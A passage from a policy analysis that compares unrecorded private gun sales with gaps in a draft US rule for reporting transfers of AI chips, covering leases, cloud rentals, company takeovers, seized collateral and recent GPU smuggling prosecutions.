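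| What counts as one item | GPUs an owner could transfer per quarter without a report | Per year | Sellers needed to move 140,000 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 100 | 400 | 350 |
| One eight-GPU server | 800 | 3,200 | 44 |
| One 72-GPU rack | 7,200 | 28,800 | 5 |

In Grunewald and Fist's smuggling model, a small vendor in the middle of the range sells about 390 GPUs a quarter, and would have to report if each GPU counted toward the limit but not if each server did. If the roughly 70 vendors that journalists found all sold servers and stayed just within the limit, they could move up to 224,000 GPUs a year without a report, well above the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

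Counting GPUs would mostly solve the problem, but Nvidia has changed how it counts them. A Blackwell GPU has two pieces of silicon in one package. In March 2025 Jensen Huang said Nvidia should have counted it as two, and the company named a planned rack "NVL144" on that basis before going back to 72. BIS could instead add up processing performance, as it does in the November 2026 rule on data centers. A limit of 1.6 million points would allow about 100 H100s, however the seller packaged them, and fewer of any faster chip.

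The draft also leaves a gap by listing only 4A090. BIS classifies some AI servers by a feature other than their chips, such as encryption, and marks those that contain controlled chips with a code ending in ".z". The November rule covers these codes along with 3A090 and 4A090, according to Morrison Foerster. Under the draft, a company selling a server classified as 5A992.z could argue that it had nothing to report.

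The drawback of counting every GPU is that the seller must list eight serial numbers for each server instead of one. This takes little work for a running server, because Nvidia's software can display the numbers. A disposal firm with 200 unplugged servers in a warehouse would have to switch them on or get the list from the manufacturer, but it probably tests the servers before selling them anyway.

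### Leased servers

Investors now buy GPUs to lease them out, so the company using the GPUs does not own them. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was raising about $20 billion through a separate company that would buy Nvidia GPUs and lease them to xAI for five years. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led the financing of a $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment to be leased to xAI. If each GPU cost $50,000 including its share of the server, $5.4 billion would buy about 108,000 of them.

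Suppose a finance company in Tokyo buys 120 servers from a distributor in Singapore, installs them in a landlord's data center in Osaka, and leases them to an AI company. Under the CNAS draft, the distributor must report the sale because 120 items exceed the limit on either count. The report names the finance company and the landlord, but not the AI company.

If the finance company leases the same servers to a different AI company a year later, nobody has to file anything. The draft excludes "temporary changes in possession such as loans and leases" from ownership changes, and the servers haven't moved. If the new customer moves the servers to its own building, the move is reportable, but the report names the customer only because the customer runs the building.

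Leaving leases out is reasonable because a finance company wants its servers back, or at least its rent, and so has a reason to know where they are. Investigators who traced one of the 960 GPUs to the finance company could ask for the lease. A man who sells a pistol to a neighbour, by contrast, has no further interest in it and probably no paperwork.

However, a smuggler only needs to possess a GPU, not own it. A dishonest customer could lease servers through a shell company, ship them to China and stop paying, and a finance company that had already collected most of the rent might not try hard to find them. The finance company could be part of the scheme. A seller might also call a sale a lease. Under American commercial law, such a lease counts as a sale on credit if the customer can't cancel and can buy the equipment for a token price at the end. BIS could make a similar argument from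 the word "temporary" in the draft, but the draft sets no time limit.

Some state gun laws limit how long a person can lend a gun without a background check. Colorado's limit is 72 hours, and the lender may be liable for any harm the borrower unlawfully causes with the gun. A longer loan needs a check unless another exemption applies. Gun owners complain that such limits turn ordinary favours into crimes. The objection is fair when someone is storing a friend's rifle, but much weaker for a commercial lease of 120 servers under a contract drafted by lawyers. A five-year lease also covers most of the six years that the big cloud companies expect to use their GPUs, so for tracking purposes it is closer to a sale than to a loan.

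The easiest improvement would be to add the lessee's name to reports that the owner already has to file. That would identify the AI company in Osaka, but not the company that took over the lease a year later.

### Rented computing time

A company that leases a server has the use of a particular machine and can often move it. A company that rents computing time sends its work to chips in somebody else's data center, so it can't smuggle them, though it can train an AI model on them. Some cloud contracts fall between the two, with the provider keeping the machines in its building but reserving whole machines for one customer for years.

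BIS long treated renting as outside the export rules. It advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that a company providing computing capacity exports nothing to its customer, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This apparently let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the biggest importers of American AI chips, but also cites smuggling as a suspected factor.

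The November 2026 rule restricts rentals by requiring a licence for chips going to foreign data centers that provide Chinese companies with a lot of computing power. Separate data centers count together toward the limit of about 760 H100s if they share work over a network. If an existing data center exceeds the limit by taking on a new Chinese customer, BIS considers the change of use an in-country transfer, according to WilmerHale. So a transfer can occur without the chips moving, changing owners or leaving the data center's possession.

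Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule may also require a licence when the customer is not Chinese but is training models for a Chinese company. If the data center won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

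BIS also claims that part of this was already the law. Since October 2023, its rules have required a licence to supply advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS now interprets those words to include a Chinese company that buys the chips for use elsewhere, or that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable, and a company that had relied on the 2009 advice would have an obvious defence. But a Chinese company that pays for every chip in a data center and uses all of them is hard to tell apart from an owner.

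Little of this is reported. Suppliers must file reports to use an exception for data centers that provide computing only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, but ordinary rentals below the limit go unreported.

Nvidia's own plan has a similar gap. According to Moran, Nvidia said in late November that foreign "neo-clouds", newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, would have to confirm the location of their chips through its Fleet Intelligence monitoring system. A location check could show that a GPU was still in Osaka, but not who was renting it.

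A general duty to report rentals would give the government its best view of who is using the most powerful chips. But cloud companies have large numbers of customers, many of whom rent for a few hours, and the reports would expose what their customers are working on. A high reporting threshold, like the one in the November rule, would exclude most of these rentals. Even so, the duty would fit poorly in a chip notification rule, which is meant to find missing hardware, because a GPU doesn't go missing when a customer rents time on it.

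### When someone buys the company

When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, xAI's data center in Memphis already held 200,000 GPUs, by xAI's own account. The sale gave a new parent company control of those chips without anyone moving a server or writing an invoice for one. An unreported transfer would have mattered little in this case because the deal was between American companies and made headlines, but the sale of a small private company can go unnoticed.

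Grunewald and Fist wrote that a change in the ownership structure of "the entity possessing the item", such as a merger, "may" be an ownership change if a new entity gains control over the item. Because of the word "may", companies have to guess which changes count. The word "possessing" is also hard to reconcile with the exclusion of leases. If an AI company leases 960 GPUs, the lease doesn't count as an ownership change, but a later sale of the AI company might, even though the company owns none of the chips.

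Even a clear duty to report such a sale would fit badly with the rest of the draft, which requires the old owner to report the new one. When investors sell a company's shares, the company owns its chips both before and after, so it would report a transfer from itself to itself. The report would be useful only if it also named the parent.

Suppose a shell company in Tokyo owns 100 servers with 800 H100s, and a buyer in Shenzhen acquires all its shares. The name on every invoice stays the same. Because 800 H100s exceed the limit in the November rule, BIS could argue that the servers now provide restricted computing power to a company with a Chinese parent, and that this needs a licence. With 750 H100s, BIS would have to rely on its other rules, and in either case it would first have to learn of the sale.

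Other rules already deal with changes of corporate owner:

- The State Department requires companies registered under its arms rules to report a change of ownership within five days. If a foreign buyer is to gain ownership or control, they must give at least 60 days' notice before the sale.
- A company with a federal gun dealer's licence must tell ATF within 30 days if control of the company changes, even if this happens through the sale of a parent company.
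- BIS doesn't let a company transfer an export licence to another party without its written approval. It has no general rule that companies owning controlled goods must report when someone buys them.

The first two rules apply to businesses that already have to register or hold a licence, so the agency has a list to update. Ordinary GPU owners are not on any such list.

Guns that belong to organisations raise the same problem. Many people have put machine guns, silencers and other weapons covered by the National Firearms Act into trusts so that several trustees can lawfully use them. Since 2016 ATF has required fingerprints, photographs and background checks for every "responsible person" in a trust that applies to acquire such a weapon. But if the trust adds a trustee after ATF approves the application, it doesn't have to tell ATF until it next applies. The trust is still correctly registered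 as the owner, but ATF may not know about everyone who now has access to the gun.

When a company acquires an ordinary pistol, an officer fills in Form 4473 and undergoes the background check. The company can then hand the pistol to an employee who has not had a check. But in Colorado, when an organisation acquires a gun in a private transfer, every person it authorises to have the gun must pass a check before taking possession.

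Companies could report changes of control much more easily than every change in their shareholders, because the shares of large companies trade every day, while changes of control are rare and already involve lawyers. Changes of control also matter because the buyer's nationality can change which export rules apply. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials have investigated over possible diversion, began as part of a Chinese gaming company, a connection that a rule tracking only the names of chip owners would not have recorded. The main argument against a duty to report changes of control is that most company sales don't affect how the chips are used. That supports limiting the duty to sales with a foreign buyer, as the State Department does with its 60-day notice.

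### When a lender takes the chips

CoreWeave raised its $2.3 billion loan in 2023 through a subsidiary set up for the purpose. If such a borrower stops paying, the lender may be able to seize the GPUs or, if the subsidiary's shares are also collateral, take over the subsidiary. A takeover would be a change of control like any other company sale, with the same uncertainty about whether it counts as a transfer.

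American commercial law usually lets the lender take the GPUs themselves without a court order if it can do so without a breach of the peace. The borrower generally remains the owner until the lender sells the GPUs or agrees to keep them in place of the debt. Under the CNAS draft, moving foreign servers to the lender's warehouse would be a location change, and selling them later would be an ownership change.

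When a lender sells a borrower's chips, the borrower would have to file the report, though by then it may be bankrupt, have no staff, and not know who bought them. The lender chooses the buyer and keeps the paperwork, but it has no duty to report. BIS could fix this by requiring whoever arranges the sale to file the report.

In the United States, lenders usually leave another record, a notice filed with a state office to warn other creditors of the lender's claim on the borrower's property. Investigators can search these notices, which name the borrower and the lender. The notices rarely help identify a particular chip, because lenders may describe the collateral as "all assets" and need not list serial numbers.

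Federal law treats loans secured by guns much more strictly than loans secured by GPUs. A pawnbroker who accepts a gun as security needs a dealer's licence and must log the gun when it arrives. When the owner repays the loan, the pawnbroker has him fill in a Form 4473 and runs a background check before returning the gun. A lender that seizes 5,000 GPUs from a failed cloud company and sells them to an American broker has no such duties.

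A special rule for seized GPUs would matter most when rents fall, because defaults tend to come together. Several lenders could end up holding thousands of GPUs at once, all wanting to sell quickly and with no experience of vetting buyers of controlled goods. The rule may add little while rents are rising, since seizures are probably rare then and investigators can easily find a big lender. The reporting burden would be light because a lender needs a list of the equipment to sell it.

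### Which event would hide the most chips

Leases probably hide the current user of more chips than the other transfers do. Nobody publishes the share of GPUs on lease, but the purchase for xAI alone may involve about as many GPUs as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled to China in a year. If leased GPUs were abroad, though, BIS would usually still know their owner and location from the draft's reports. A company sale could affect even more chips at once, but the biggest deals are public, and the main risk is quiet purchases of shell companies. Seized collateral should normally involve the fewest chips.

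Counting servers as single items is the worst of the four for tracking hardware, because it would hide whole shipments. A distributor could send 800 GPUs abroad every quarter without BIS receiving any serial numbers or the buyer's name or address. This way of counting would also help the medium-sized resellers who matter most in the smuggling estimates. It is the easiest of the four to correct, since BIS would only have to define an item as a GPU or set the limit in processing performance.

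## Which sellers supplied crime guns and smuggled chips

A large unrecorded share of trade is a weak point only if diverted goods pass through it. Most privately sold guns never turn up at a crime scene, and most used servers probably go to ordinary businesses. Evidence on gun diversion comes mainly from prisoners and trafficking investigations, while evidence on chip diversion comes from a small number of criminal cases, most of them brought since 2025.

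### Where prisoners got their guns

Among prisoners in a 2016 federal survey who had a gun during their offence, 10 percent said they had bought it from a licensed dealer, 25 percent had got it from a family member or friend, 43 percent had got it on the street or underground market, and 6 percent had stolen it (Merrill-Francis, McGinty and colleagues, 2021, *Association between gun owner attitudes and their behavior in private firearm sales*). Most of the rest said they had found the gun or that someone else had brought it to the crime.

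Both sides of the gun debate use these figures. Supporters of universal checks argue that criminals avoid dealers because dealers run checks, so the law should cover the sellers criminals use instead. Opponents answer that thieves and street sellers won't run checks whatever the law requires. Each argument depends on how the street sellers got their guns, which the survey did not ask.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which ran the survey, defined the street market as illegal sources such as drug sellers and people who deal in stolen goods. None of its published categories covered a law-abiding stranger who advertises one pistol, so a prisoner who bought from such a person might have answered "street" or "other". The family and friends category also includes more than private sales. Only about 8 percent of the prisoners had bought a gun from someone they knew or traded with them for one.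 The others in the category had borrowed or rented the gun, received it as a gift, or had someone buy it for them.

Prisoners can describe only how they got a gun themselves, not its earlier transfers. If a man sold a pistol to his neighbour, a burglar stole it, and a drug dealer bought it and resold it to a robber, the robber would truthfully report a street purchase, though the gun had passed through an unrecorded private sale. Occasional private sellers could therefore have supplied less than a tenth of these guns directly and a much larger share indirectly. Some prisoners may also have said "street" to protect a friend.

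In 2015, Philip Cook and two colleagues published interviews with 99 inmates of Chicago's jail. Most of the men got guns from people they already knew, and few had stolen one or bought one from a shop. They were wary of strangers, who might be police. This suggests that a private owner who sells one gun to a stranger is rarely a criminal's direct supplier, although the sample was small and covered only one city.

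### How many guns occasional sellers pass on

Merrill-Francis and colleagues also surveyed 1,444 gun owners in spring 2016. Sixteen percent, or 238 people, had ever sold a gun privately. Two-thirds of those sellers had sold one or two guns, 17 percent had sold three to five, and 14 percent had sold six to ten. One percent reported selling more than ten.

Most sellers were therefore occasional, but they did not necessarily sell most of the guns. If each seller sold the number in the middle of the range they chose, and those in the top group sold 15 each, people who sold one or two guns account for about a third of the total, and those who sold more than five account for over 40 percent. This rough calculation probably understates the role of large sellers, since traffickers have little reason to join a survey or answer it honestly.

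About 69 percent of sellers had sold to a relative, friend or co-worker, and 16 percent to someone they did not know personally. On their most recent sale, 44 percent had looked at a permit or arranged some kind of background check. Sellers who thought they were responsible for making sure a buyer was eligible were much more likely to have made one of these checks. Sellers who had sold more than two guns were less likely to think they had this responsibility.

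These results describe legal owners' habits. They cannot show how many of the guns reached criminals, because sellers usually don't learn what happens to a gun after the sale.

### What ATF's trafficking cases count

ATF has published two large reviews of its own investigations. The first, *Following the Gun* (2000), covered 1,530 cases from 1996 to 1998 involving about 84,000 guns. Straw purchasers appeared in almost half of the cases and unlicensed sellers in about a fifth. Corrupt licensed dealers appeared in fewer than a tenth of the cases but accounted for nearly half of the guns, because a dealer can divert hundreds before anyone notices.

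The second review, published in 2024, covered more than 9,700 investigations from 2017 to 2021. Unlicensed dealing was the most common channel, at about 41 percent of cases, and accounted for more than 68,000 guns, or 54 percent of the total. Straw purchasing made up about 40 percent of cases. Thefts from dealers and from private owners were less common.

That is strong evidence that unrecorded sales supply criminals, but we can learn little from it about people who sell one gun. The 68,000 guns average about 17 per case of unlicensed dealing, so these sellers were mostly small traders who should have had a licence. Selling one inherited shotgun is usually legal, so ATF normally has no reason to investigate the seller. Such sellers would rarely appear in its figures even if many crime guns passed through them.

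The reviews' findings also depend on where ATF chose to look. Its investigators follow up patterns such as one buyer whose guns keep turning up at crime scenes, so they are more likely to find straw purchasers and busy unlicensed dealers. The 68,000 guns in five years come to about 13,600 a year, equal to less than 1 percent of the estimated 1.6 million people a year who get a gun without a check. Most of those people are presumably harmless, but ATF's cases can't be used to estimate what share of the others it missed.

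Better records of private sales would only partly solve the problem of straw purchases. The dealer's form names the straw purchaser, who then hands over the gun, in an unrecorded transfer, to the person who paid for it. A universal background check law would also cover that handover, but someone who has already lied on a federal form is unlikely to arrange a second check.

### The chip cases

Four kinds of seller could feed chip smuggling:

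- a one-off private seller, such as a company that replaces its own servers and sells the old ones
- a broker
- a shell company, which has little or no real business
- an established firm that trades normally but gives false paperwork about where the chips are going

The table classifies the main cases from 2025 and 2026. Values marked "alleged" come from charges that prosecutors had not proved at the stage shown.

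| Case | Type of seller or buyer | Quantity or value | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Broker | Tens of millions of dollars (alleged) | Two owners arrested, 2025 |
| Janford Realtor and Brian Raymond, Florida and Alabama | Shell company supplied by a reseller | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped (alleged) | Four people charged, November 2025 |
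| Hao Global and Alan Hsu, Texas | Shell company | $160 million exported or attempted; about $50 million reached China | Both pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, New York and Virginia | Intermediaries using straw purchasers (alleged) | More than $30 million seized | Both pleaded not guilty; trial delayed |
| Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English | Brokers using other companies' names (alleged) | 750 servers sought for about $170 million; deal collapsed (alleged) | Charged |
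| Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun, linked to Super Micro | Established firm's insiders, a broker and a foreign buyer | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted (alleged) | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang a fugitive |
| Greg Lui and Earthmade Computer, California | Established firm with false paperwork (alleged) | More than $300 million (alleged) | Lui arrested, October 2026 |
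| Keelung case, Taiwan | Unclear | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which entered China (alleged) | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Established cloud company | No diversion proven | Under US investigation |

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence across the five cases, but does not match them to defendants. Some cases may therefore be further along than the table shows.

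### Shell companies and brokers

Hao Global is the best-documented case because its owner, Hsu, admitted the crime. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the guilty pleas as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Hsu received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to help pay for H100s and H200s. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, he founded the company in 2014, but it did no business until October 2024, when he began buying chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quoted a US attorney as saying the company had "virtually no assets or resources".

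Hao Global bought from a supplier in North Carolina. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a related affidavit by a BIS agent, describes a Houston company, apparently Hao Global, that bought at least $60 million of GPUs from a global technology company in the United States. These were large sales between two American companies, and the seller knew the buyer's name. The CNAS draft would not have required reporting them. Even if it had, the report would have named Hao Global correctly, and someone would still have had to ask why a company with no assets wanted $60 million of GPUs.

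The case against Gong and Yuan involves the same Hong Kong logistics company that helped fund Hsu's purchases. Prosecutors allege that people working with the two men obtained GPUs through straw purchasers and falsely claimed the goods were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. As with guns, a straw purchase leaves a record with the wrong name on it. The Wire China reported that both men pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that a Houston judge delayed a trial in June 2026, which appears to be theirs. The judge also dropped an order for White House records on the policy of letting vetted Chinese customers buy some Nvidia chips.

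The Janford case is the closest to a private resale. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Janford Realtor never took part in a property deal, and prosecutors call it a front for buying GPUs. Raymond allegedly supplied some of the GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama. Maruccia reports that Janford also paid other sellers. The 400 A100s allegedly exported to China were shipped between October 2024 and January 2025, when that model was more than four years old, so some may have been second-hand, but the published summary of the charges doesn't give their origin.

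Less is public about the other two broker cases. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* accuses Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who owned and ran ALX Solutions, of illegal exports. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes how Zheng, Kelly and English tried to buy servers from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand. Of the 750 servers, 600 contained restricted chips, according to The Daily Signal, and the deal had fallen apart by February 2024.

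### Established firms with false paperwork

The largest case concerns people inside the supply chain. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, and that the company then sent many of them to China. They allege that servers worth at least $510 million were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, that would be about 10,000 GPUs.

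In this case, an established manufacturer sold to a Southeast Asian buyer that an FBI official called a "pass-through company" and that may have had little purpose of its own. Prosecutors also say the defendants deceived the manufacturer's auditors and a Commerce Department inspector about where the servers were. If so, neither a report naming the buyer nor an inspection of its warehouse was enough to reveal the diversion.

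Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two men. Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and Sun's plea doesn't settle the case against Liaw.

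Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 he told manufacturers that servers were for users in Malaysia and Singapore, then sent them to China (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* takes the dates from the government's announcement). According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, the indictment cites one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. If each server held eight GPUs, the order included 216 GPUs at about $35,000 each. At that price, the $300 million in the headline would buy roughly 8,500 GPUs. The 27-server order would have exceeded the CNAS limit of 100 items if BIS counted GPUs, but not if it counted servers.

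Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China. At eight GPUs per server, that would be 592 of 1,040 GPUs.

Megaspeed, by contrast, is still under investigation by the Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?*. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of shipments. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still looking into it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

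### How much is smuggled, and Nvidia's changing account

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of Nvidia's rack systems weighs nearly two tons. That November, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo made a weaker claim, telling reporters that data centers were so complex that smuggling was "extremely difficult and risky".

Huang has since abandoned the 2025 position. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still said that Nvidia had followed the export rules and never knowingly diverted chips. If the Super Micro charges are accurate, $510 million of servers were on their way to China at about the time Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. The weight of a full rack was also irrelevant, since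 most of these cases involved much smaller servers.

Huang placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". This accurately describes the route in the Super Micro case, where Nvidia supplies Super Micro, which sold to the Southeast Asian company, which allegedly supplied China. But prosecutors say a co-founder of Super Micro, Nvidia's direct customer, was among the people directing the scheme.

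Most newer figures on volume are in dollars, so they are hard to compare with the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls. At $50,000 each, that is 20,000 GPUs, or 80,000 a year if the pace held. The newspaper counted only sales it could document. The $1 billion may overlap with shipments in the Super Micro case, so the two figures can't safely be added.

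The Southeast Asian company in that case bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, which would be roughly 50,000 GPUs at the same price. Prosecutors haven't said how many in total went to China. Still, a single alleged scheme of this size makes an estimate of tens of thousands a year look cautious and Nvidia's old claim look untenable.

### Would small sellers show up in court?

None of the cases in the table centers on a company that made a one-time sale of its own used servers. Established firms account for most of the value of the shipments that defendants admitted or prosecutors allege were completed. Super Micro's $510 million and Earthmade's $300 million make up about nine-tenths of the total, depending on what "tens of millions" means in the ALX case. Shell companies and brokers account for nearly all the rest.

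Large schemes are easier to catch, though. The complaint against Zheng, Kelly and English credits Nvidia and Super Micro with alerting the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. A new customer who wants a single used server may not attract the attention that an order for 750 does. Prosecutors also have reason to prefer cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if they had picked cases at random, the lack of one-off sellers among the seven American cases would be consistent with such sellers being behind up to about a third of all cases.

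The smugglers' suppliers provide a better test, because investigators who seize a smuggler's records should learn where he bought his chips, whether the sellers were large or small. Hsu had a big American supplier, Lui allegedly ordered from a manufacturer, and the alleged Super Micro scheme used servers straight from the factory. If smugglers on this scale had relied on dozens of small owners, some of those owners should have appeared in the court papers. Small owners seem a plausible source only in the Janford case.

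Large buyers have practical reasons to prefer big suppliers. Anyone equipping a Chinese data center wants hundreds of matching servers, and collecting 10,000 GPUs from companies that each sell eight would take 1,250 deals. A legitimate distributor can fill the order with new machines in a few weeks if someone lies about the destination.

A separate trade in small lots could still exist. The American cases are weak evidence of where the small vendors that reporters found in China got their stock, because many of the chips may never have passed through an American smuggler. A tighter system for large orders could also push buyers toward used servers from small owners, even if few buy them now.

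Federal agents could test whether one-off resales are a serious source of smuggled GPUs by tracing the hardware they already hold. In Operation Gatekeeper alone, they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. If agents traced each seized GPU's serial number to its first buyer and asked how it was resold, they could count how many came from new factory orders and how many from small owners. ATF publishes similar statistics on crime guns every year. A few hundred GPUs would be enough to answer the question, at least for the smugglers whom agents catch.

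## Whether the comparison between guns and GPUs holds

Few one-off sellers appear in the smuggling cases, so the worry about small GPU resales rests largely on a comparison with private gun sales. Set out as an argument, the comparison runs:

1. Private gun sales largely escape recording.
2. Private gun sales supply people whom the law bars from having guns.
3. Small resales of data-center GPUs share the features that cause both of these results.
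4. Therefore small GPU resales would escape a chip notification rule, and this would matter.

The conclusion claims that GPU resales escape reporting and that this matters. The first claim is true if no authority receives a record of the resales. The second is true if enough of the chips sold this way reach barred buyers to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The first can be true without the second. For example, almost all sales of used office printers go unrecorded, and this isn't a concern.

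The two premises about guns are fairly well supported. Federal law does not require a record of most private sales, and half of the private buyers in the 2015 survey had no background check. ATF's trafficking cases show that unrecorded sales supply criminals.

The premise that GPUs are similar to guns needs more work, because the features that let a sale go unreported differ from those that make it harmful. A sale tends to go unreported when there are many sellers, none needs a licence, and the item works anywhere. A sale tends to do harm when a barred buyer needs only one or two of the item and has few easier ways to get it.

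### How many owners there are

Americans own about 400 million guns, and nearly 30 million adults acquired one between 2021 and 2024. Any of these owners could sell a gun to a neighbour.

AI chips have far fewer owners than guns. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

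The world total is therefore about 20 million, of which 5.8 million belong to owners other than the five companies. Subtracting Chinese companies' official purchases (about 1 million), CoreWeave's chips (850,000) and xAI's (550,000) leaves roughly 3.4 million. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns the rest, but the main groups are dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, firms that want their own hardware, and research laboratories.

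A rule binding five companies would cover most AI computing power, whereas no rule on so few owners could cover most guns. But smugglers don't seem to get their chips from those five. Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips went through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If they all came from the 3.4 million H100-equivalents that the five companies don't own, about a fifth of those had gone to China, with the interval running from under a tenth to almost half.

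That total covers 2024 and 2025. Counted in chips, Epoch's figures are 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. The 2024 figure is close to Grunewald and Fist's 140,000.

The number of chips in small hands can also rise while their share falls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that even if governments can easily track most chips, the rest may be enough for a large unmonitored training run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development, so he has reason to worry about small gaps in tracking. The arithmetic supports him, since one percent of 3.4 million H100-equivalents is 34,000.

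Even so, gun owners must far outnumber the smaller owners of chips. If there are a few thousand of these chip owners, BIS could write to every one once it had a list.

### Price, identity and power

Radcliffe Haughton paid $500 for a handgun in a parking lot. At Barkr's prices, a used server with eight H100s costs $200,000 to $240,000. Few people pay that in cash, so the sale usually leaves a bank record and an invoice. A gun dealer's fee for running a check is a noticeable part of the price of a cheap pistol, but the cost of filing a form is trivial compared to the price of a server. An honest GPU seller therefore has less reason to skip the paperwork than an honest gun seller.

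Guns and GPUs both carry serial numbers, which criminals tamper with. Unlike a pistol, however, a modern GPU can also prove its identity cryptographically, as Transformer explains. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times its authenticated reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. But the GPU has to be switched on, connected and configured to answer. If no reply came, officials would know that the chip might have gone astray but not who had sold it.

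A pistol needs only ammunition, but an H100 needs about 1,470 watts of power, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. Eight of them need about 12 kilowatts, as much as ten average American homes, and a room with suitable wiring and cooling. Running 10,000 takes a site with about 15 megawatts of power. Barnett suggests that satellite images and studies of power infrastructure could help governments check for hidden chips.

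Power supply would help to find a large cluster, but not to reconstruct the sales through which it got its GPUs. One server could run unnoticed in an ordinary office building, so small resales are easier to miss than large ones.

### How many small sales make a cluster

One gun is enough for a murder, whereas, according to Barnett, training a leading AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Smaller clusters have produced strong models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. By contrast, Quartz reported in 2025 that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips.

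The table shows how many eight-GPU purchases each of these would take, assuming that every GPU costs $27,500, the middle of Barkr's range for a used H100, and draws as much power as an H100.

| Cluster | GPUs | Eight-GPU purchases | Cost of GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 | 256 | $56 million | 3 MW |
| Barnett's lower figure | 10,000 | 1,250 | $275 million | 15 MW |
| Barnett's higher figure | 100,000 | 12,500 | $2.75 billion | 147 MW |
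| Chinese firms' 2025 plans, several sites | 115,000 | 14,375 | $3.2 billion | 169 MW |

A broker who made one such purchase every working day would need five years to gather 10,000 GPUs. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds that earlier generations of chips stayed in use for training leading models for roughly four years, so his first purchases would be out of date before he finished. Ten brokers could do it in six months, but sellers would start to notice ten people buying servers every day.

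Supply is another limit. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, in 2024. If owners resold 1 percent of those each year in lots of eight, that would be 27,000 GPUs in about 3,400 sales. A smuggler building a 10,000-GPU cluster in a year would have to be the buyer in more than a third of those sales. The 1 percent is a guess, since nobody has counted resales, but the calculation shows how large the small-lot trade would have to be before it could supply a training cluster.

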